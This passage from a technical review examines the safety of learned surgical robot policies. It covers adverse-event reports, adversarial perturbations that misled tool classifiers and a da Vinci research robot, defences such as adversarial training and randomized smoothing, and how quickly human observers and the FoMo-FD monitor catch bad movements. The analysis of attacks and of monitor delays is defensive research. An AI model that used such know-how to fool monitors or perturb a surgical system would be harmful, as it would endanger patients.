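The categories overlap, and "unintended operation" is broad. It covers instruments that moved without a command, but also ones that simply didn't work. (The study's abstract gives this category 8.6% of all reports, while its results give 10.1%, the figure that matches the table.)

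Video problems seldom led to a reported injury, but they often ended the robotic operation. The team switched to another technique in 53% of these cases and postponed the procedure in 34%. In almost all cases involving broken pieces, the team interrupted the operation to search for them.

These figures can't be turned into failure rates, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported and because reporting habits change. Reports rose from an average of about 550 per 100,000 procedures in 2004–2011 to about 1,000 in 2013, yet injuries and deaths per procedure stayed roughly level from 2007. Alemzadeh and colleagues link the rise partly to a change in how the manufacturer reported broken instruments, and to publicity about robotic surgery.

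The reports are also a weak guide to causes. Most reports of deaths contained little or no information about what had happened. If an altered image caused a learned control policy to push a needle too deep, a nurse or company employee might report only a punctured vessel.

### AI-assisted navigation and the TruDi reports

The same problem has come up with a product that uses AI. TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Its maker added machine learning in 2021, after about three years on the market. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026), the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and has received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events since.

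At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to the reports. In most cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong position for an instrument inside the patient's head. One patient reportedly leaked fluid from around the brain, a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another's skull, and two allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery. A surgeon moved the instrument in these cases, but a misled policy would follow the same alleged sequence, from a false position to a wrong movement to an injury.

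Both stroke patients have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. The system's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the product or its AI and the injuries. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims.

The rise from eight reports to more than 100 is worth investigating, but it doesn't show that the AI was at fault. Reuters doesn't say how many operations were done before and after the change, so growing use might explain part of the rise. The FDA also sometimes gets several reports of one incident. Most of the alleged errors concerned the position of the instrument, but the company described the machine learning as identifying anatomy and planning a path, so any fault could lie in tracking technology older than the AI.

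### Finding hazards before an accident

Accident reports arrive late and contain little explanation, so engineers also try to work out in advance how a system could hurt someone, for example how a robot could cut the common bile duct. Manufacturers do this as part of the risk management that medical device standards require.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways each part of a system could fail and what would follow. In a common version, the team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores. Suppose the team scores a wrong cut 10 for severity, 2 for frequency and 8 for detection, which gives 160. A dropped tissue fragment with scores of 4, 8 and 5 also gets 160, even though the wrong cut would harm the patient more. The frequency score is also a guess for a policy that has never been used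 on patients, and it means little against an attacker who chooses when the failure happens.

FMEA works best when a part breaks. In the wrong-duct case, the camera, the network and the arm might all work as their designers intended. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is better suited to this. It was developed by Nancy Leveson of MIT, a co-author of the adverse-event study, and it treats an accident as a failure of control. The analyst maps who or what can command each action, and then asks how each command could be unsafe. For the command "cut", STPA's standard questions give four cases:

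- The robot cuts when it shouldn't, because the policy has taken the common bile duct for the cystic duct.
- It cuts the correct duct too early, before the clips are in place.
- It stops cutting too soon and leaves a half-open duct.
- It doesn't cut when it should, and the operation stalls.

The analyst then looks for ways each case could arise, including an altered image, and writes a rule to prevent it. For the first case, the rule might be that the robot must not cut until something other than the policy has confirmed which duct is between the blades. A surgeon checking the same camera image would be only a partial safeguard, because surgeons have often misread such images. An X-ray of the ducts taken during the operation would not depend on the camera image. Nassar and colleagues name this X-ray, alongside the critical view, as a basis for safe surgery.

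## How robust are surgical vision models, and can they be made more robust?

Smoke, blood and poor light can cause errors in a surgical vision model even without an attacker. Instruments that cut with heat produce smoke, wet tissue reflects the endoscope's lamp, and blood can cover the tip of an instrument within seconds. Surgeons are used to working with such images, but a neural network trained on clear ones may perform poorly on them.

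Most of the evidence comes from perception models, which interpret images but don't control the robot. They outline instruments, identify tools, recognise the stage of the operation or estimate the distance to tissue. When separate programs handle perception and planning, an error in one of these outputs passes directly to the planner. A learned policy doesn't produce these intermediate outputs, so nobody can convert a poor score for outlining instruments into a rate of bad movements. The scores do still show how similar networks react to similar images.

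### Fake blood and a fog machine

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SegSTRONG-C*, ran a competition in instrument segmentation, the task of marking every pixel that belongs to an instrument. They steered the arms of a dVRK above animal tissue, recorded the movements, and had the robot repeat them under different conditions. They changed the tissue in the background, blew in artificial fog, added fake blood, or turned down the camera light. Each altered frame therefore has a clean counterpart with the instruments in the same place.

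The dataset had 17 recordings, each with 300 frames from both cameras of the stereo endoscope. Teams trained on 11 clean recordings and got three more to check their models. The organisers kept the last three, filmed from a different camera position, for the test. The teams knew which kinds of corruption to expect but had no real examples of smoke, blood or low light from the robot. Ten teams submitted a model.

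The table gives Dice scores, which measure how much the predicted area overlaps the true one, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match).

| Model | Clean | New background | Blood | Smoke | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, a standard medical network | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| SETR, a transformer | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| SAM 2, a large general-purpose model | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
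| U-Net with varied training images | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| ICVS-2AI (first place) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| UBCRCL (second place) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

SETR detected almost nothing in the dark. SAM 2 did well in blood and smoke without any training on these recordings, but the organisers guided it by marking a few points on and off the instruments in the first frame.

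In smoke or against bright tissue, the models marked areas as instrument where there was none, while with blood or low light they missed parts of the real instruments. A planner that relied on these outlines might steer around an instrument that isn't there or fail to avoid a real one.

Ding and colleagues then asked whether the models failed because the images were unfamiliar or because the instruments were hard to see. They retrained the U-Net on recordings with the same corruption as the test. Its score rose from 0.66 to 0.87 in smoke and from 0.58 to 0.79 in low light, still well below 0.94. When they trained it on all the conditions and randomly varied the colour, contrast and orientation of the training images, it scored about 0.95 in blood, 0.96 in smoke and 0.91 in low light. Most of the information was therefore still in the images, but the network needed training to use it.

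The main difficulty is collecting enough real examples. In these tests, the model came close to its best score only when the set of corrupted recordings was about half the size of the clean training set.

### What the best teams did

The leading teams made their own degraded images. ICVS-2AI trained an image generator on 1,496 clear and 220 smoky frames from a private set of laparoscopic videos, then used it to add realistic smoke to the competition's clean images. Its segmentation network was nnU-Net, a self-configuring version of U-Net. The team added no low-light images, yet it had the best low-light score. Ding and colleagues attribute this to a strong model, but standard nnU-Net training also varies brightness, contrast and gamma at random, which seems at least as likely a reason.

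UBCRCL darkened its training images, added fog and covered random areas. It also used an existing depth model to estimate the distance to each point in the scene, and gave these estimates to its network. Distance should depend less on colour and lighting than the raw image does. The team scored highest on images with blood and on those with new backgrounds, but it changed several things at once, so its scores can't show how much the depth estimates contributed.

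Cleaning up the images first was less reliable. Team SK trained one network to remove smoke, blood and darkness before a second network outlined the instruments. This approach scored about 0.90 in blood and 0.91 in smoke but only 0.54 in low light, slightly below the plain U-Net.

The organisers give the winners' average over blood, smoke and low light as 0.9394. No team reached that figure, which averages the best score for each condition, two from ICVS-2AI and one from UBCRCL. Each team's own average was slightly lower, at about 0.93.

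A more serious limitation is that the teams knew in advance which corruptions would be tested. They could prepare for smoke by adding it to their training images, but a real operation may bring glare, a dirty lens, or smoke and blood together. The competition tested each corruption separately and had no category for glare. The instruments also moved without touching the tissue.

### Another camera, another operation

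Vision models can also fail on clear images. In *Limited generalizability of single deep neural network for surgical instrument segmentation*, Kitaguchi, Fujino and colleagues (2022) trained a network to outline three instruments in videos of bowel operations on patients. They used training images from 85 operations, all recorded with the same camera system, and then changed one condition at a time. Their main measure was mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 in which an instrument counts as found only if the predicted outline fits it closely.

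| What changed | Test videos | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0.941 |
| Camera system | 5 | 0.866 |
| Type of forceps | 3 | 0.772 |
| Type of operation | 16 | 0.588 |

The score fell most when the type of operation changed, dropping to 0.468 in gallbladder removals, even though the instruments and the camera stayed the same. The researchers had excluded blurred and misty images, so smoke and poor focus can't explain the drop. The network seems to have relied on the background behind the instruments in bowel surgery.

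The forceps result is harder to interpret. Kitaguchi and colleagues tested whether the network would label three unfamiliar instruments, including a needle holder, as the one kind of forceps it had learned. If the network did not give the needle holder that label, its score would drop even though its answer was reasonable.

The test sets were small, and the training images were varied only by mirroring, much less than the SegSTRONG-C teams varied theirs. A newer network with more varied training would probably lose less performance. But a policy could still behave differently if a hospital replaces its camera or a manufacturer adjusts the camera's colours in an update, even when nobody has changed the robot.

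### Letting the model adjust during the operation

Training data can't cover every hospital and every kind of smoke, so some researchers let the model adjust to the video while it is in use. *Test-time adaptation for surgical instrument segmentation under visual degradations* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this on recordings of robotic surgery in pigs. The team digitally added blood, blur, darkness and smoke, each at three strengths, for a total of 12 conditions.

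Many image networks rescale their internal signals using means and variances stored during training. In a very dark picture the signals are weaker, so the stored values no longer match them. The simplest form of adaptation recalculates those values from the incoming video. More complex forms also adjust some of the network's weights to make its predictions more confident or more consistent with the previous frame.

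Recalculation alone raised the average Dice score from 0.853 to 0.886, and the elaborate methods added less than 0.002. Almost all of this gain came from the darkest condition, where the fixed model scored 0.37 and the researchers' own adaptive method scored 0.87. Over the other 11 conditions, the fixed model was slightly better, averaging 0.897 compared with 0.889.

Jiang and colleagues repeated the test on five recordings they had not used to choose the model. Adaptation again raised the model's score sharply in severe darkness (from 0.33 to 0.81), but the fixed model scored higher in 10 of the 12 conditions.

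The method was supposed to adapt only when the model's uncertainty was high, but it updated on 81% of frames. Uncertainty was also a poor guide to whether an update would help. In smoke, uncertainty rose and the model updated often, but its outlines got worse. The full method took 71 milliseconds per frame on a laptop, compared with 10 for the fixed model and 11 for simple recalculation.

A more sensible design might adapt the model only when the picture is very dark, which software can measure directly. Brightening the picture before the model processes it might be simpler still, but none of the five methods compared did that. Adaptation also has drawbacks that a Dice score can't measure. The model in use is no longer exactly the one that somebody tested, and an attacker who alters the video could influence how it changes.

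The smoke in this study may also have been too easy for the model. The fixed model still scored about 0.90 in the heaviest digital smoke, while Ding and colleagues' plain U-Net fell to 0.66 in real fog. The models and recordings differed, so this comparison is only weak evidence. But Ding and colleagues built their benchmark because they distrusted digital effects, which can leave out some consequences of a real change, such as the extra sensor noise in a dim picture.

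### Recognising the stage of the operation and judging depth

A robot that performs a procedure needs to know which stage it has reached. *Towards Robust Algorithms for Surgical Phase Recognition via Digital Twin Representation* (2024) describes a model that identifies the stage from a digital twin, a structured description of the scene extracted from the video, instead of from the raw images. On heavily corrupted videos of gallbladder operations in patients, it was 80.3% accurate, 3.9 percentage points better than the ordinary model. On a different set of robotic gallbladder recordings, it was 67.9% accurate, a gain of 16.8 points.

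The largest gain, 90.9 points, came on the developers' own robotic dataset, where the digital twin model scored 99.8%. The ordinary model must therefore have scored about 9%, so the gap reflects its failure as much as the new model's strength. An intermediate description seems to help more with unfamiliar operating rooms than with damaged images. This makes sense because the program that extracts the description still has to work from the damaged image.

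An error in depth estimation can send a needle or blade too deep, even when the movement is otherwise correct. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Endoscopic Depth Estimation with Synthetically Corrupted Data* (2024), even the mildest level of two kinds of simulated sensor noise increased a model's typical error by more than a third, and stronger noise made it only slightly worse. A developer who tests only severe noise could therefore miss that mild noise is nearly as harmful. *EndoDepth* (2024) proposes a single robustness score for depth models, averaged over disturbances that occur in real endoscopy. This makes models easy to rank, but the average can hide a total failure in one condition, as it would for SETR's results.

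These benchmarks used disturbances that nobody had designed to fool the model. Other researchers have attacked surgical vision models deliberately.

### Making a classifier name the wrong tool

In one of the earlier attacks on surgical vision, Ding and Möller (2021), in *Generating adversarial images to monitor the training state of a CNN model*, measured the weaknesses of a network that named one of seven tools in frames from gallbladder operations on patients. They used only ten images per tool. In one test, which used no hidden pattern, they gradually blended an image of one tool into an image of another. In about a third of 4,200 cases, the network named a tool other than those two at some point during the blend.

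*Minimally Distorted Adversarial Images with a Step-Adaptive Iterative Fast Gradient Sign Method* (2024) ran a larger test on a newer network, using 1,400 images that the network had classified correctly. The white-box attack changed each image in small steps until the network misclassified it. At the largest step size, the attack succeeded on every image, and a single step was enough for 1,050 of them. That step appears to have changed each colour value by one brightness level out of 256, which is too small a change to notice on a screen.

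The attacker could usually also choose which wrong label the model gave. The researchers tried to make the model label each image as each of the six other tools, for 8,400 attempts in all. At the largest step size, five of the seven versions of their method succeeded every time, and the other two failed in 10 and 286 cases. Jin and colleagues' steering attacks gave them far less control over their robot, shifting the chosen joint by less than 5%, but controlling a movement is harder than changing a label.

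The test used frames with only one tool in view, and the attack changed single frames, which made the attacker's task easier. A program that combined its answers over several seconds of video would be harder to fool with one altered frame, though a perturbation in every frame could still mislead it.

### GUARDIAN

Some models describe an action as a triplet of instrument, verb and target, such as "grasper, retract, gallbladder". A robot could use these descriptions to track what the surgeon is doing. In *GUARDIAN*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2025) attacked such models and tried to protect them by training them on adversarial images, processing each image before the model received it, and having the model estimate its own uncertainty.

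Their defences nearly tripled the score for complete triplets under attack, from 8% to 23.58%, but the defended model was still wrong most of the time. Recognising triplets is difficult even on unaltered video, where models often confuse similar actions, so it is fairer to compare this result with the defended model's score on clean images than with 100%.

The uncertainty estimate may be the most useful part for a robot. Even if the model is usually wrong under attack, the robot can leave the decision to a person when the estimated uncertainty is high. This only works if attacks raise the estimate, and an attacker can try to cause wrong predictions with low estimated uncertainty.

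### Defences on a working robot

Jin and colleagues tested two well-known defences on the dVRK, but only with ACT performing debridement on a phantom. The table gives the number of successes in ten trials.

| Images the policy received | No defence | JPEG compression | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 9 | Not reported | 3 |
| Fixed perturbation | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Per-frame perturbation | 0 | 3 | 2 |
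| Photometric perturbation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

JPEG compression divides a picture into small blocks and describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. It then rounds the amount of each pattern, most heavily for the finest ones. Adversarial perturbations with a tight size limit often consist of fine detail, so the rounding removes part of them. A photometric perturbation mostly changes overall brightness or contrast, which JPEG is designed to preserve.

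This defence takes little computation and needs no retraining. However, Jin and colleagues overstate its success when they write that it mitigates the fixed perturbation "almost fully". With ten trials each, the rises from six successes to eight and from none to three could easily be due to chance. They also report no attack designed to survive the compression. An attacker who knows that the robot compresses its images can include that step when computing the perturbation, and defences that clean the image have often failed against attackers who did this.

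Adversarial training puts the attack into the training process. At each step, the computer looks for a perturbation δ that changes the policy's movement as much as possible, then adjusts the weights to reduce that change. In outline, the training minimises

‖π_θ(i, p) − a‖² + β · max_δ ‖π_θ(i + δ, p) − π_θ(i, p)‖²

The first term rewards copying the demonstrator's action a. The second penalises the policy for changing its movement when the image changes slightly, and β sets the weight of this penalty. Jin and colleagues tried three values of β and kept the lowest, because the higher ones made the policy even worse on clean images.

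Even so, success on unaltered images fell from nine in ten to three in ten, mostly because the robot no longer grasped precisely. Under the fixed perturbation, the trained policy did no better than the undefended one and may have done worse, with three successes to the undefended policy's six. It had two more successes than the undefended policy under the per-frame perturbation and no more under the photometric one.

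The loss of precision is plausible. A policy has to move differently when the foam is 2 mm further left, but that shift changes only a small part of the image. Training the policy to ignore small changes can also teach it to ignore the shift. With only 80 demonstrations, it had few examples to show which small changes matter.

Jin and colleagues suggest that the photometric perturbation remained effective because, unlike the fixed one, it adapts to each image. That can't be the whole explanation, because the per-frame perturbation adapts too and the policy succeeded twice against it. The photometric perturbation also has no fixed size limit, which probably made it harder to learn to resist.

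This result comes from one policy on one task, apparently trained once, so it doesn't rule out adversarial training for surgery. More demonstrations or a weaker penalty might preserve more precision. But a robot that fails seven times in ten without an attack would be useless in surgery, even if it resisted attacks well.

### Cancelling a change of lighting

The two defences failed completely against photometric change, yet the simplest kind is easy to remove. Suppose that an attacker or a lamp changes every pixel value i to c·i + b, with c greater than zero. The image's average m then becomes c·m + b, and its spread s, measured as the standard deviation, becomes c·s. If the software subtracts the average from every value and divides by the spread, it gets

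(c·i + b − c·m − b) / (c·s) = (i − m) / s

The policy would receive the same input as from the original image, whatever the lighting. Recalculating the stored averages in Jiang and colleagues' study probably worked for a similar reason, though it acted inside the network rather than on the image.

The cancellation is inexact when some pixels are fully white or black, because the camera has lost their original values. The correction also doesn't fully remove a change in gamma or the effect of a lamp that brightens only one side. A large pool of blood would shift the image's average, so the correction would alter the colour of everything else. Jin and colleagues' photometric perturbation can also add finer detail, which the correction would not remove. They did not test this correction or a policy trained on randomly varied lighting, although both need much less computation than adversarial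 training and would also help against natural changes.

### What randomized smoothing can guarantee

A defence that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one. Randomized smoothing instead provides a mathematical guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter established one form of this guarantee for classifiers in 2019. The software makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common label.

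The guarantee depends on how far an attacker can shift the picture compared with the noise. If the shift is small, the noisy copies of the altered image look much like noisy copies of the original, so the classifier can't give very different answers to the two groups. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and q the probability of the most common label, which has to be more than one half. No perturbation can then change the answer if its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared changes, is below

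R = σ · Φ⁻¹(q)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and q = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(q) is about 2.33 and the radius R is about 1.16.

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. With a radius of 1.16, an attacker who spreads the change evenly can move each value by only 1.16/√150,528, or 0.003, which is about three-quarters of one grey level. Changing every value by a full grey level gives a norm of 1.52, which is outside the guarantee, and that seems to be the single step that fooled the tool classifier on 1,050 images.

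Changes that a person could see are much further outside the radius. Brightening every value by 0.05 has a norm of 19.4, nearly 17 times the radius. A patch that covers 1% of the image and changes its values by 0.5 has the same norm. To cover either change at the same q, σ would need to be about 8.3, more than eight times the range from black to white. No network could recognise anything through that much noise.

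The calculation also takes time, because the software has to estimate q from samples. To be 99.9% confident that q is at least 0.99, it needs about 690 noisy copies of a frame to all get the same label. At 10 milliseconds per copy, the speed of Jiang and colleagues' fixed model, one frame takes nearly seven seconds. Running copies in parallel would help, but a robot can't wait long for each frame.

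Lighting changes need a different kind of noise. The software can brighten or darken the whole image by one random amount instead of adding separate noise to each value. If the standard deviation of that amount is 0.1 and the top label again has a probability of 0.99, the guarantee covers any uniform brightness change of up to about 0.23, as long as no pixels reach pure black or white. This range includes the change of 0.05. The guarantee covers only uniform brightness changes, so it doesn't apply if an attacker adds even a faint pattern.

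### From labels to movements

A policy outputs numbers, so there is no most common label to choose. One option is to average the movements it produces for the noisy copies, but a few extreme outputs can shift an average a long way. Suppose one joint can move up to 5 mm in either direction per step and the average movement is zero. With σ = 0.5 and nothing else known about the outputs, a perturbation of norm 1.16 could still shift the average by up to 4.9 mm, so this bound guarantees almost nothing.

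The median works better. With the same noise and radius, the median movement for any altered image must lie between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the movements for noisy copies of the original. If those percentiles are 0.7 mm and 1.4 mm, no perturbation within the radius can push the smoothed movement outside that range. The bound is nearly worthless if the policy's movements vary widely across the noisy copies.

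That condition is hard to meet in surgery, because noise with σ = 0.5 would hide a thin suture or the edge of a duct. Jin and colleagues' random-noise trials used noise too faint to notice, so they don't show how a policy would perform with this much. The policy would need training on very noisy images, which could make it less precise, just as adversarial training did. Smoothing can also bring back a problem that Diffusion Policy reduces, which is that the average or median of two good movements may be a bad one.

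A guarantee for one movement also doesn't limit where the instrument ends up after a series of them. An attacker could push each movement towards the edge of its certified range, and the errors could add up. Even with no attacker, the certificate only guarantees that a small change to the image won't change the policy's output much. A policy that mistakes the common bile duct for the cystic duct in a clean image could be certified to make the same mistake in every slightly altered version of it.

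## Would a surgeon or an automatic monitor stop a bad movement in time?

No defence tested so far reliably stops an altered image from changing a policy's movement, so the next chance to protect the patient comes while the instrument is moving. A surgeon watching the screen could take over, or a runtime monitor, a program that watches the running policy, could raise an alarm. In the one small test with human observers, they took two to six seconds to notice an attack. The most accurate monitor tested on surgical tasks takes about one second on average to raise an alarm, but its developers did not test it on adversarial images.

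### Nine students with a key to press

The human figures come from an experiment that Jin and colleagues call informal. Nine students from their laboratory who were not involved in the project watched recordings of the debridement task on the phantom under disruptive attacks and pressed a key when they noticed something abnormal. There were 27 trials, so each student probably watched one recording of each of the three attacks.

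The researchers measured the time from the start of the attack to the keypress. They also measured how far the instrument had strayed from the path it took when they reset the scene and ran the policy on clean images.

| Attack | Mean time to keypress | Mean deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed perturbation | 6.3 s (± 1.2) | 11.7 mm (± 2.0) |
| Per-frame perturbation | 1.8 s (± 0.6) | 12.1 mm (± 1.4) |
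| Photometric perturbation | 5.2 s (± 1.1) | 43.4 mm (± 1.2) |

The students caught the per-frame attack first because computing each perturbation visibly slowed the video. An attacker with a faster computer would avoid this slowdown. The deviation grew more slowly in that attack (an average of 6.7 mm per second) than in the photometric one (8.3 mm per second), so the instrument's speed doesn't explain the earlier detection. With the other two attacks, the students tended to press the key only after a failure, when the gripper had already drifted off the task board or missed its grasp.

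The study reports no trials with unaltered recordings, so we can't tell how often the students would have pressed the key when nothing was wrong. An observer who suspected every movement would react very quickly in this test but would be useless in an operating room. Two clean runs from the same starting position would also differ a little, and the smaller deviations are hard to interpret without a figure for that difference.

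### Would a surgeon do better?

A surgeon has some advantages over the students. The console gives a magnified, three-dimensional view, and a surgeon who has asked the robot for a particular stitch knows roughly where the needle should go next. Under augmented dexterity, the policy would also run for only a few minutes at a time, which is easier to watch closely than a whole operation.

But the students had an easier job in other ways. They knew something might go wrong, had nothing else to do, and only had to press a key. A surgeon would have to stop the policy, take over the arms in whatever position they had reached, and decide what to do with the tissue or needle in the jaws. Learned policies also make and correct small mistakes in ordinary use, as SRT-H did about six times per procedure. A surgeon who has watched a robot recover from dozens of clumsy grasps may reasonably wait a moment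 to see whether it recovers from the next.

Most research on how long a person needs to take over from an automatic system comes from driving. In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025) used a da Vinci console as the controls of a simulated car. Fifteen licensed drivers kept their heads out of the console and typed a text message while the car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds. Then an alarm sounded and the driver had to take over. Some alarms came three seconds before the car would hit a pedestrian, and others were false.

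The earlier driving research they cite found takeover times of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when there was no immediate hazard. The longer times are a poor guide to how quickly a surgeon who is already watching the instruments would react. But even 1.9 seconds is worryingly long when a needle is moving wrongly in tissue.

A da Vinci console has a sensor that detects whether the surgeon is looking into it. A manufacturer could use this sensor to pause a policy whenever the surgeon looks away, but it can't detect whether a surgeon who is looking is paying attention.

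*Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* says surgeons tend to become immersed in the console, where they can't clearly see the patient, the robot or the team, and block out the rest of the room. Collisions between a robotic arm and the assistant or patient are common. Staff in the simulated operations for *Team members’ reflections in debriefings after simulated robot-assisted surgery* were also concerned about immersion. It might help a surgeon notice a bad movement inside the patient, since the picture has their full attention, but it would make them slower to notice an arm moving strangely outside.

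Colleagues at the bedside can compensate by speaking up. However, according to the review of workflow disruptions, they may disengage when the surgeon controls more of the instruments, because they have less to do. A surgeon who hands some of the work to a policy could disengage for the same reason.

A related danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine does even when there are signs that it is wrong. Levendovics and colleagues cite studies in which people were bad at long periods of passive monitoring and usually trusted the automation too much. How far this applies to surgeons supervising a learned policy is unknown, and nobody can measure it in ordinary operations until such policies are in clinical use. Patients interviewed for *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* worried about surgeons relying too much on the robot,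 and all of them expected the surgeon to be physically present. Their concern is reasonable, but the interviews did not measure how surgeons behave. A simulator study could do so by having surgeons supervise a reliable policy for an hour and inserting a single failure.

Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025), in *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, give another reason not to rely on the supervisor. A person who has to decide when to step in must watch constantly and correctly predict what the robot will do next. The researchers prefer a robot that asks for help, which requires a program that can tell when help is needed.

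### How FoMo-FD learns what normal looks like

FoMo-FD (2026), a monitor developed by Huang and colleagues, raises an alarm when the camera picture no longer changes as it does during successful runs. It learns only from successes, so its developers don't have to collect failures or guess what they will look like. They tested it on two simulated tasks (picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post) and two tasks on a physical dVRK with synthetic tissue (retracting tissue and inserting a small tube called a shunt). An ACT policy performed each task while a fixed camera and a camera at the instrument's wrist recorded it.

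The first step is to reduce each frame from 150,528 values to 2,048. DINOv2, an existing image encoder, turns the frame into a set of features, which a second network then compresses. Most of the original values are little help in judging whether the task is going well.

The second step uses a world model, a network that learns the range of pictures that normally follow a given set of movements. Its input is four compressed frames and the next four movements that the policy commands. The physical robot took about ten steps per second, so the model predicts about 0.4 seconds ahead.

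The world model uses flow matching, as π0 does, but it turns random numbers x₀ into the compressed picture x₁ that really came next, not into a movement. Part of the way along, at a fraction τ, the numbers are

x_τ = (1 − τ)x₀ + τx₁

and the network learns the direction of travel, x₁ − x₀.

The third step runs this process backwards. The monitor takes the picture that has just arrived and works out which random numbers ε̂ would have led to it, given the earlier frames and the commanded movements. It then computes the score

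r = ‖ε̂ / σ‖²

where σ is the standard deviation of the random numbers used in training. An ordinary picture leads back to ordinary random numbers, and a strange one leads back to extreme numbers and a high score. With 2,048 numbers and a perfect world model, normal pictures would score 2,048 on average, with a standard deviation of 64.

Huang and colleagues tested a simpler method, in which the same world model predicts one picture and the monitor measures how far the real one differs from it. This caught only 19.7% of failures in the wrist view, probably because tissue can settle in several normal ways after the same pull, so a single prediction is often wrong even when nothing has failed.

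### Nineteen successful runs and one threshold

A real world model isn't perfect, so the developers need data to decide which scores are too high. They use conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from past successes in a way that limits false alarms. For each task, they ran the policy until they had N = 19 successful runs and noted the highest score in each. They then sorted these 19 peaks from lowest to highest and used the one at position

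k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the threshold, where α is the accepted rate of false alarms and the brackets mean rounding up. With α = 0.05, k = 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 peaks.

If the next successful run and the 19 old ones are all of the same kind, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest peak. The new run therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of beating all the others and setting off a false alarm. Nineteen is the smallest number of runs that works for a 5% limit. With 18, the formula would set the threshold at the 19th peak, which doesn't exist. Lowering the limit to 1% would take at least 99 successful runs, and 0.1% would take 999.

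The 5% limit on false alarms is an average over all the sets of 19 runs the developers could have collected. An unlucky set could contain only unusually smooth runs, which would make the threshold too low. The chance that the actual false-alarm rate is above 10% is 0.9¹⁹, or about 13.5%. The limit also applies to each camera separately, so a system that responds to an alarm from either one could have a false-alarm rate of up to 10%.

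More importantly, the guarantee doesn't cover missed failures, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. The guarantee also depends on future successful runs resembling past ones, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. This condition could fail with a new camera, a different surgeon's way of exposing the tissue, an update to the policy, or a patient whose tissue looks unlike anything in the calibration runs. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and expect each new setting to need its own successful runs for calibration. That is difficult in surgery, because someone would have to run the policy on comparable tissue before its alarm had a valid threshold.

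### 320 failures and 80 successes

Huang and colleagues tested the monitor on 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones. In the wrist view, it detected 95.6% of the failures and raised false alarms in 2.5% of the successes. In the fixed view, it raised no false alarms but detected only 46.2% of the failures.

The table gives some of the individual results. The delay is the time from the start of a failure to the alarm, measured only for failures that the monitor detected.

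| Failure | Setting | Detected, wrist view | Detected, fixed view | Mean delay, wrist view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle dropped | Simulation | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 0.44 s |
| Needle held insecurely | Simulation | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1.77 s |
| Needle in an unfamiliar starting position | Simulation | 20 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3.44 s |
| Ring not lined up with the post | Simulation | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 2.33 s |
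| Artificial blood over the picture (needle task) | Simulation | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0.07 s |
| Grip on tissue lost | Phantom | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.07 s |
| Shunt not lined up | Phantom | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1.58 s |
| Camera picture frozen | Phantom | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1.70 s |

The mean delay across all detected failures was 0.98 seconds, with a large standard deviation of 1.71 seconds. The researchers measured the delay by replaying recordings at their original speed, and it includes computation time.

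The wrist view did better mainly because it showed the contact between instrument and object from close up, though the fixed view was enough to detect all 40 failures in tissue retraction. A da Vinci in a hospital has an endoscope and no wrist cameras. The endoscope sits much nearer to the tissue than a camera at the side of the room, but it doesn't follow the instrument tip as a wrist camera does, so neither detection rate can be assumed to hold for it.

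The researchers caused 230 of the failures, for instance by opening the gripper or shifting the robot's movements. The other 90 were mistakes the policy made without interference. The wrist-view monitor caught 98.7% of the failures the researchers caused but only 87.8% of the policy's own mistakes, and the lower figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use. These results come from the main model, which did a little better than average. Over four training runs, the wrist-view monitor caught an average of 93.4% of failures, with an average false alarm rate of 4.7%.

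Two false alarms in 80 successful runs is also a small count. The usual 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate runs from about 0.7% to 8.7%, and the alarm would be much less useful at the high end.

### About 8 mm before the alarm

The photometric attack put Jin and colleagues' gripper 43.4 mm off course in an average of 5.2 seconds. If the error grew at a steady rate, it grew by about 8.3 mm per second. A monitor with a delay of 0.98 seconds would then allow

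0.98 s × 8.3 mm/s ≈ 8 mm

of error, even if the alarm stopped the arm instantly. That is a large improvement on 43 mm, but it is still more than the 5 mm of extra pull that took the grasper in the earlier example past the threshold for potential tissue damage. If the alarm only called the surgeon, who then took another 1.9 seconds to take over, the error would reach about 24 mm.

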